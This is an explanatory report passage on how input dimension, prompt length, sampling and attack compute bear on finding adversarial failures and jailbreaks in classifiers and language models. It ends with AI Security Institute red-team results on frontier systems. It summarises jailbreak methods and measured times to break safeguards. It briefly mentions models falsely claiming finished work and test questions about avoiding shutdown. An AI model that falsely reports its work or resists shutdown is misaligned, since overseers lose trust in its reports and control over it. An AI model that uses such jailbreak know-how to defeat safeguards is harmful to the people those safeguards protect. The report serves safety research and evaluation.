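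## Does a larger input space make failures easier to find?

Every added input variable gives testers more combinations to check. Some researchers go further and argue that high dimension itself creates failures and puts them so close to ordinary inputs that an adversary can easily reach them. If they are right, a language model with a million-token window is vulnerable because its input space is so large, and better training can do little about it.

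Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. Their input dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to specify one input, is easy to count. A color picture has three brightness values per pixel, so the input dimension is 12,288 for a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and 480,000 for one of 400 by 400. An adversarial example is a picture that a classifier gets wrong after someone has altered it too slightly for a person to notice.

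### Concentration of measure

The theoretical case rests on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces that can be pictured on a globe. The northern hemisphere covers half of the surface. A strip that extends south of the equator by a tenth of the globe's radius, about 640 kilometers on Earth, adds 5 percent. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the northern hemisphere and the same strip cover at least 99.6 percent.

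This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1 on a sphere of radius 1. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. It is often large when there are only three, but with 1,000 it is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so nearly every point lies close to the equator and a random point almost never lands near a pole.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. They used an older geometric result, the isoperimetric inequality. It states that if a region covers at least half the sphere, then the region together with a strip of given width around its edge is at least as large as a hemisphere together with a strip of the same width. Suppose that a classifier labels at most half of all possible inputs "cat". The inputs with other labels then cover at least half of the space, and a strip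 of width ε around them brings the total to at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. For large n that is nearly everything, including most of the cat region. So almost every input that the classifier labels "cat" is a short step from one that it labels as something else, whatever the shape of the boundary between them.

Pictures fill a cube instead of a sphere, because each brightness value lies between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube, but the published statement has an error in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the corrected form, which follows from the original proof. Take a random picture from a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong,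 or that an adversary can push it into another class with a mean squared distortion of at most γ, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

Mean squared distortion is the average of the squared changes to the n brightness values. U is the density of the class at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. It equals 1 when the pictures are evenly spread and is larger when they cluster.

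With γ = 10⁻⁵, the typical change is about 0.3 percent of the brightness range, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. For evenly spread pictures, the formula gives these lower bounds:

| Picture size | Brightness values (n) | Share misclassified or open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | at least 0.69 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | at least 0.95 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | at least 0.9998 |
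| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | at least 0.99999998 |

The growth depends on how one defines a small change. The formula contains n only in the product nγ, which is the square of the total length of the change. At a fixed γ, the total change allowed to the adversary grows from 0.35 for the smallest pictures to 2.19 for the largest. If the total were fixed instead, the bound for evenly spread pictures would be the same at every size. Fixing the change per pixel is reasonable because it is closer to what a person would notice, but a higher dimension then helps the adversary because more tiny changes can add up.

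### Enlarged digits

Images spread evenly over the input space would look like television static. In photographs and drawings, neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so real classes cluster tightly and U is large. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues, who proved the theorem, doubted that dimension is the main cause of adversarial examples.

They explained why with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. Replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b² but adds no information. They proved that an adversary can fool every possible classifier of the original digits with a total change of ε if and only if a total change of bε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the enlarged digits. Enlarging a picture also multiplies its total length by b, so relative to that length, the best possible classifier is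 exactly as robust as before. In the formula, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger n.

Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers much easier to fool at the larger sizes. Shafahi and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered pictures with their correct labels. With this training, the total change that the classifiers could withstand doubled whenever the width of the picture doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. So the extra weakness at larger sizes came from ordinary training and not from the digits.

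Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Both sets had ten classes and almost the same dimension, 3,136 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that image complexity explains more of this vulnerability than the number of pixels does.

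### Why ordinary networks get weaker with size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, also look for the cause in the classifier. Their argument starts with a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds the results. Developers usually begin training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the signal strength steady as it passes through the network.

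An adversary who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative one by ε. All the changes then push the output the same way, by a total of about

d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d

Random noise of the same size moves the output by only about ε, because most of its effects cancel. A larger input therefore makes the neuron more sensitive to deliberately chosen changes, but not to random ones. Going from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400 increases √d by a factor of 6.25, yet a tester who used random noise would find both sizes equally stable.

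Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same square-root growth for a wide range of deep networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof applies at initialization, before training changes the random weights, and treats the network as linear over small distances. It also leaves out residual networks, in which signals can skip layers, as they can in modern language models.

To check whether the effect survives training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, sensitivity still grew with √d. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then. They then compared photographs that had 256 pixels per side without enlargement to reduced copies. With adversarial training, the full-size photographs gave a better trade-off between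 accuracy and vulnerability. Additional pixels can contain useful information, and a classifier that learns to use it may gain more than the adversary does.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Enlarging a picture by copying pixels adds dimensions but no detail, so experiments with enlarged pictures may be a poor guide to real high-resolution pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, which varied the number of dimensions by a factor of 39 while keeping the subject of each picture the same.

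They used three collections of images: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food, and 17,411 images from ten AI image generators. For the third collection, the classifier had to identify which generator had made each image. For every collection and resolution, they trained four types of network in four ways: with no defense, with image compression, with software that removes noise, and with adversarial training. They trained and tested each of the resulting 192 networks at a single resolution.

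For each picture that a network classified correctly, the researchers looked for the smallest distortion that would make the network misclassify it. They recorded the distortion size at which attacks succeeded on 90 percent of these pictures. The table gives this figure for the most robust network in each case, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Collection | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
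| Vegetable seeds | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Food | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| AI-generated images | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

From the lowest to the highest resolution, the distortion the adversary needed fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 23-fold for AI-generated images. For the seeds, the typical change to a brightness value fell from about 6.6 steps to 1.7 on the 256-level scale. The trend held at other success rates too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the trend was strongest for the AI-generated images because telling generators apart depends on faint cues.

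The square-root result predicts that the distortion would fall 39-fold, since the tolerable change per value would shrink by a factor of 6.25 and the distortion is the square of that change. On the food and AI-generated images, the fall among undefended networks ranged from about 6-fold to 130-fold. So the rule predicts the direction correctly but the size only roughly.

An adversary who wanted one particular wrong label needed, on average, between 2 and 4 times as much distortion as one who would accept any wrong label, and up to 6.5 times as much for the hardest target class. The extra distortion shrank in absolute terms as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, under assumptions like those of the original theorem, the extra distortion needed to choose the label becomes negligible in relative terms as the dimension grows.

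Those assumptions fail badly for real pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around the class's pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most. They wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn). λ rose with resolution in every class, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially with n. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. A class with the average λ would fill about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube at the lower resolution and about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁰⁰ at the higher.

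The density U must be at least 1 divided by that volume, so the lower bound becomes

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ))

With γ = 10⁻⁵, πγ is about 0.00003, which is much smaller than λ. The exponential is so large that the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. Even with λ = 0.80, γ would have to be about 0.25 before the bound could be useful. A change that large would shift every brightness value by about half of its range and destroy the picture.

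The volume estimates are rough. The method needs more pictures than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to generate at least 30,000 variants per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. But the estimates would have to be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude for the bound to be useful.

If a class occupies a tiny volume, a robust classifier is possible but not guaranteed, because the classes may still lie close to each other. The study therefore supports the claim that attacks get easier with dimension, but undermines the best-known explanation for it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle the cause, which may be high-dimensional geometry combined with the way real pictures are distributed, or the architecture of neural networks.

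Their experiment suggests that the number of inputs to the network isn't the whole explanation. One of the four network types received every picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its original resolution. It therefore always had the same number of inputs, but on the undefended food pictures the required distortion still fell 6.5-fold. However, classifiers for larger pictures made fewer mistakes before any attack, so they could still be more accurate at very small distortions.

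### Effective dimension

Most possible images look like static and no camera would produce them, so the number of pixels may exaggerate the size of the problem. Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, notes that the intrinsic dimension of the inputs may be much lower than the nominal one. He suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension, and reducing it if necessary, as a way around theorems that apply only in high dimensions.

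A low dimension among natural pictures doesn't settle how a classifier behaves on unnatural ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the two. By one measure, the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. They then mapped the inputs that a standard network assigns to the class with more than 90 percent confidence. Starting from random static, they adjusted the pixels until the network was confident, and repeated this many times. To measure how widely the results were spread, they used the participation ratio

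(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are here the variances along each independent direction. If only one direction has any variance, the ratio is 1. If all 3,072 have the same variance, it is 3,072. Natural photographs scored about 10, and the network's own "cats" and "trucks" scored about 3,060. On larger photographs, the network's region spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Most of those inputs would look like static to a person.

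A region that extends in nearly every direction of a space tends to be close to any given point in it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with an ellipsoid placed at random in a cube of 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions, roughly the same as between two random points, but only about 50 if it has all 3,072. Consistent with this, among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to attack. But even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than the set of natural photographs. This correlation doesn't prove that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, though Salvatore and colleagues think doing so is probably necessary.

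Ordinary users rarely submit static, so the low dimension of the set of natural pictures is a good reason to expect decent average performance. It protects much less against an adversary, who can submit pictures outside that set.

Researchers can also study effective dimension by limiting the directions in which the adversary can move. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let attacks change only a random selection of the input values. On a standard network for photographs with 150,528 values, the success rate dropped substantially only when the adversary controlled less than about 10 percent of them. If the network's weakness had been confined to a few pixels, an attack limited to a random tenth of the values would usually have missed it.

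Godfrey and colleagues found that the size of the allowed change and the share of values the adversary controls can be traded against each other. Let ε be the most that any single value may change, and let the adversary control m of the n values. The success rate then depends almost entirely on

ε · (m/n)

An adversary who can no longer change half the values can compensate by changing the rest twice as much. If the limit applies to the total length of the change instead, the square root of m/n replaces m/n. The same relationships follow from a simple linear classifier, which supports the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. The experiments selected values at random, and a carefully chosen set could work better for the adversary.

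The linear classifier also shows that a model with a low effective dimension can still be vulnerable to tiny changes across many pixels. Its output is w · x + b, where x is the picture, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its effective dimension is 1, because only movement along w changes the output. But that direction can involve every pixel, so many tiny changes add up as they do in the neuron described earlier, and the classifier is as vulnerable as the square-root result predicts.

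A tester who knows w, however, can draw an envelope on one axis, because the single number w · x determines the output for every possible picture. Low effective dimension therefore makes a system easier to check if someone can identify the directions that matter, but it doesn't by itself make failures rarer. Flight control engineers have this advantage in testing when a few physical variables determine how the aircraft responds.

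### From pixels to tokens

The results for images depend on an adversary who makes many changes, each too small to notice. An adversary can't do this with text, because any change to a token replaces it with a different token.

Shafahi and colleagues have a version of their theorem that counts changed values and ignores how much each one changes. If the adversary may alter k of the n values, the lower bound is

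1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n)

The same kind of inequality holds for sequences of tokens drawn independently at random. In a random sequence of a million tokens, U is 1, so changing 3,000 of them would be enough to move the sequence into another class with a probability of at least 0.9998. People don't write random tokens, so this result is less alarming for models with long context windows than it seems.

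Suppose again that only ten tokens out of a vocabulary of 200,000 could sensibly follow at each position. Sensible prompts then make up about 10⁻⁴³⁰ of all 100-token sequences, so U is about 10⁴³⁰. If the adversary changes all 100 tokens, exp(−k²/n) is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The bound is far below zero, as it was for the photographs. Concentration of measure therefore gives no reason to think that every sensible prompt is a few words away from a jailbreak.

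Even if a larger input space made a language model's failures easier to find, it would matter less than it does for images. The image theorems concern the distance from a given input to the nearest mistake, but someone writing a jailbreak has more freedom because they have no original prompt to stay close to. However, an adversary who has a copy of an image classifier can calculate how to adjust all the pixels at once, while automated search over text is far less efficient. The image experiments can't show which of these differences matters more. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that making a model behave well over all text and images may be even harder than solving adversarial examples, but they tested only images.

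Effective dimension might still help with text if a few internal quantities predicted every kind of harmful answer. So far the evidence is discouraging. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found that features that predict the success of one kind of jailbreak transfer poorly to other kinds.

### Longer prompts

A more direct test is to see whether language models become easier to attack as the input gets longer. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies text that an adversary adds to a prompt. The paper proves a bound for a simplified kind of language model that has had adversarial training. The bound grows with the ratio

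√M_test / M_train

where M_test is the length of the adversary's addition and M_train is the length of the additions used in training. In experiments with real language models, the success rate of attacks rose with the same ratio. So longer additions do help the adversary when the training stays the same.

The training a defender needs grows much more slowly than the number of possible prompts. Making the addition 100 times longer multiplies the number of possible additions by an astronomical factor, but the ratio stays the same if the training examples become 10 times longer. This is possible because a model can generalize from its examples, whereas a tester who checks prompts on a grid learns nothing about the prompts in between. The result concerns one family of attacks, and a lower success rate doesn't guarantee safety, but the result is evidence against treating every additional token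 as another dimension that the developer must cover separately.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required software tools, along with up to 200,000 tokens of other material. The refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths, then more often as it approached the limit of its context window.

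Refusals are also an incomplete measure of danger at these lengths, because the models became worse at the tasks. With 200,000 added tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and its score on harmful ones fell by about two-thirds. Grok 4 Fast refused less often but could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some refusals had causes other than safety training. They tested only a few models, on the easiest version of the tasks, and some of the services they used to access the models may have added their own filters.

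A refusal rate that a developer measures on short prompts may not hold for long ones, and it rises with length in some models and falls in others. Hadeliya and colleagues added random material or text from ordinary sources such as novels, encyclopedia articles and other task descriptions. They did not search for the material that would do the most damage, so their results describe the typical effect of length, not the worst case.

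## Can test samples predict what a determined searcher will find?

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before releasing it, but users may later send it billions. How well the tests can predict the model's behavior after release depends on how many prompts it receives and who chooses them.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time is the solution of

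(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would have no failures. Weiser relied on the same arithmetic for the 3,000 simulations of the solar aircraft.

Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.0003, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion similar queries. To lower that bound to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

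The bound also applies only to queries from the same distribution as the tests. For the faulty keypad described earlier, a bound of 0.0003 would be correct, but it would be no help against someone who knows the code.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A test that records only whether the model failed omits how likely each prompt was to cause a failure, which is called its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both have led to a refusal, although one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other of one in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

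They concentrate on the largest elicitation probabilities, because these often account for most of the risk. If 999 queries each have a probability of one in a billion and one has a probability of 1 percent, that one query causes nearly every failure. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The highest value in a test of 1,000 queries will be roughly Q(1,000). A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one near Q(100,000), a higher value that the test probably missed.

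To estimate that value, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score that rises with p and has no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate rare floods, shows that the highest values of many different quantities follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

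ln S ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives

ln(1/Q(n)) = C · n⁻ˢ

where the constants C and s follow from a and b. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so they can extend it to larger n.

Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. Ten times as many queries reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another quarter, to 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, and the worst of a billion about once in 12. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

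Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their two base models. They had another model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and calculated the probability that each query would produce a specified harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, at most 900 times as many.

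The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten. That share was 86 percent when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more serious mistake because they give a developer false confidence. A curve fitted to all the scores is shaped mostly by ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

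The probability of one exact answer doesn't count answers that give the same advice in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted every answer that contained a key piece of information. The average forecast error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried the method on harmless users, using 100,000 sets of developer instructions and multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether the model would avoid being shut down. The average error was 0.05 overall, but 0.14 on questions where none of the instructions in the test had made the model prefer the bad option, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

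Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99 percent. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was particularly dangerous.

A developer would have to extend the line by six orders of magnitude to go from 1,000 tests to a billion queries, twice as far as anyone has checked in these experiments. Jones and colleagues think the method could work over that distance, but they acknowledge that the test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a fit to only ten points depends heavily on which queries the test happened to include. On the keypad, every code in the test would have zero probability of opening the lock, so no curve fitted to those points could reveal the correct code.

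The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues hope that this holds for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from earlier usage. But their simulated adversaries did not change their queries in response to the model's answers, as the researchers say real ones may. Their method can predict what happens when many more people try the same kinds of queries, but not what happens when someone tries a new approach.

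### Predicting ordinary traffic

Forecasts for ordinary users can be quite accurate. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, describes how the company took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer in each with a new one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and used software to label the violations. OpenAI predicted, for instance, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy.

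To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with that model's recorded behavior. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. This check doesn't cover changes in what users ask after a release, which OpenAI names as a source of error. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. Still, an error of 20 to 50 percent is small for events this rare, so a developer can probably measure typical-case behavior accurately before release.

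### Certification by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators turn such measurements into certificates. They follow the example of aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which the system has to meet it. A tester would then sample inputs from that range and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, without needing access to the system's internals. The system would pass if the bound was no higher than δ.

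The sampling works as follows. The tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, makes many small random changes to it, and records how confident the system is in its favorite wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can calculate how often a random change would cause a failure, even if none did in the sample. This is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, as in the work of Jones and colleagues. The tester then repeats the procedure for many inputs, averages the results and allows for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. To keep that error below t with a confidence of 1 − α, the number of inputs must be at least

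n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

A bound of 10⁻⁹ requires t to be no larger than 10⁻⁹. At 99 percent confidence, n is then about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, and a computer testing a million inputs a second would need roughly 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. But even the rule of three, adjusted to 99 percent confidence, requires 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Their example, a car's emergency braking system, is a proof of concept, and they leave certifying a deployed system to future work.

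The researchers describe text as a hard case. When they added random typing errors to prompts for language models, the scores often didn't follow a normal distribution, even after a standard mathematical correction. Without a normal distribution, the method can't support a formal certificate. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61 percent. But that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, so this agreement doesn't show that the method works for very rare failures.

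Levy and Perl also say that the certified failure rate no longer applies if conditions shift materially from the test conditions, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because the method treats failures as natural, random events. It therefore bounds an average over a stated range of inputs, whereas the prompt-independent certificates discussed earlier hold for prompts that an adversary chooses.

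### Repeated attempts

Even if samples can't predict what an adversary will find, a developer can measure how quickly failures accumulate as the adversary tries harder. The simplest way to try harder is to resubmit the same prompt. If each answer is safe with probability P, the chance that k answers are all safe is Pᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Across a collection of different requests, this chance can fall much more slowly.

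Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) explain the difference with a simple mathematical model in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute. Some requests are easy to get past the safety training and others are hard, so P, the chance that a single attempt gets a safe answer, varies between requests. The share of requests that still have no unsafe answer after k attempts is the average of Pᵏ over all requests.

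Suppose P is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is the average of Pᵏ, which is then 1/(k + 1). This share falls to 1 percent after 99 attempts but reaches one in a million only after almost a million. It falls slowly because some requests have a P extremely close to 1 and survive a very large number of attempts.

Now suppose that an adversary adds text to every prompt, and that P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 as a result. Even the safest request now fails a tenth of the time. The unbroken share becomes 0.9ᵏ/(k + 1), so 17 attempts are enough to bring it below 1 percent and 89 to bring it below one in a million. For large k, Halder and colleagues derive the general form

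unbroken share ≈ A · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

A is a constant, and e^(−μ) is the highest value that P can approach. ν is larger when fewer requests have P near that value. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the slow polynomial part, k^(−ν), remains. Otherwise the exponential part eventually dominates.

In their experiments on small open models, the curves were polynomial without adversarial text and could become exponential with it. The curve changed clearly for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. For a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, it stayed close to polynomial under attack. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training. A developer who measured the curve without adversarial text and used it to predict the results of an attack could get both the shape and the numbers wrong.

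Halder and colleagues study the opposite end of the distribution from Jones and colleagues. Their curves depend on the requests the model refuses longest, which matter to an adversary who wants every request answered. An adversary who needs only one harmful answer cares more about the easiest way to get it, and would probably succeed long before the curve flattens.

### Robustness measured in computation

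Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes, and one method of attack may need hundreds of times as much per attempt as another. In computer security, the work factor is the effort an adversary needs to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

They count the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those of the target model, any model that helps write the prompts, and the model that judges the answers. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, so 300 tokens and 8 billion parameters come to 4.8 trillion, or 4.8 TFLOPs. For each budget of up to ten queries, they plot the attack's success rate on harmful requests against the average computation used. They summarize each curve by the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50 percent.

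The table gives that figure in TFLOPs for 200 harmful requests and three kinds of attack. "Never" means that the attack didn't reach 50 percent within ten queries. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training.

| Model | Attack that needs the model's weights | Attack that uses a second model | Attack with ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
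| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on example answers | never | never | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3, then trained on tasks with checkable answers | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
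| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after the first stage of training, and the later stages made all three attacks easier. Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort as breaking the smaller one with the hardest attack, but less than three times as much with the easiest, which an adversary can choose. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to break with the two easier attacks and much easier to break with the one that needs its weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the safety training used natural language, while that attack produces unusual sequences of tokens. For this version of Qwen3, the effort required also varied about fivefold between categories of harm. The request that a particular adversary cares about can therefore take much less effort than a single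 figure for the model would indicate.

All of these attacks take little computing time. On one graphics processor, the faster attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request, or half an hour to an hour for all 200 requests. The slowest attack took one to three minutes per request. However, these are small open models without the filters that companies add to their products.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to defeat a specific defense. Such attacks would probably lower the costs further. The paper cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attacks of this kind broke 12 recent defenses with success rates above 90 percent, although the defenses' original tests had reported rates near zero. A measured cost depends on which attacks the tester tried, so a new attack can lower it even if the model hasn't changed.

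### Hours and budgets for frontier models

The best evidence on commercial systems comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its red team looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without a new design for each one. AISI reports finding one in every system it has tested. But it also reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the systems with the strongest safeguards took much longer to break for some kinds of request. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

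In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection was uneven, and a jailbreak for biological misuse could take 5 hours when one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences in general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies concluded that the gains came from developers' work on safeguards, not from more intelligent models.

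In 2026, AISI's team needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Expert hours like these can include a lot of automation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the team used its own software to send thousands of prompts to a system that had at first refused.

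For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-center processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best attack, an attacker could at first complete 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity exercises, while getting past every safeguard. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that share fell to 0 percent. When OpenAI switched off the blocking, the model completed 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability.

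AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, while OpenAI improved the system in response. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the exact wording of its policy, and they learned immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An outsider might therefore need considerably longer to find a jailbreak.

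The successor, GPT-6 Astra, began rolling out in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that it refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated searches, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A refusal rate on a fixed collection mostly measures resistance to attacks the developer already has, and it can't be converted into the hours needed to find a new one.

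The change from seven hours to six doesn't show a trend, because the first figure is for biological misuse and the second for cybersecurity, and the testers' tools and access also differed. The figures show that, for some requests, the strongest safeguards have increased the time testers need from minutes to hours, but they include no example of a frontier system that withstood AISI's testers altogether.

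### Cost as an envelope

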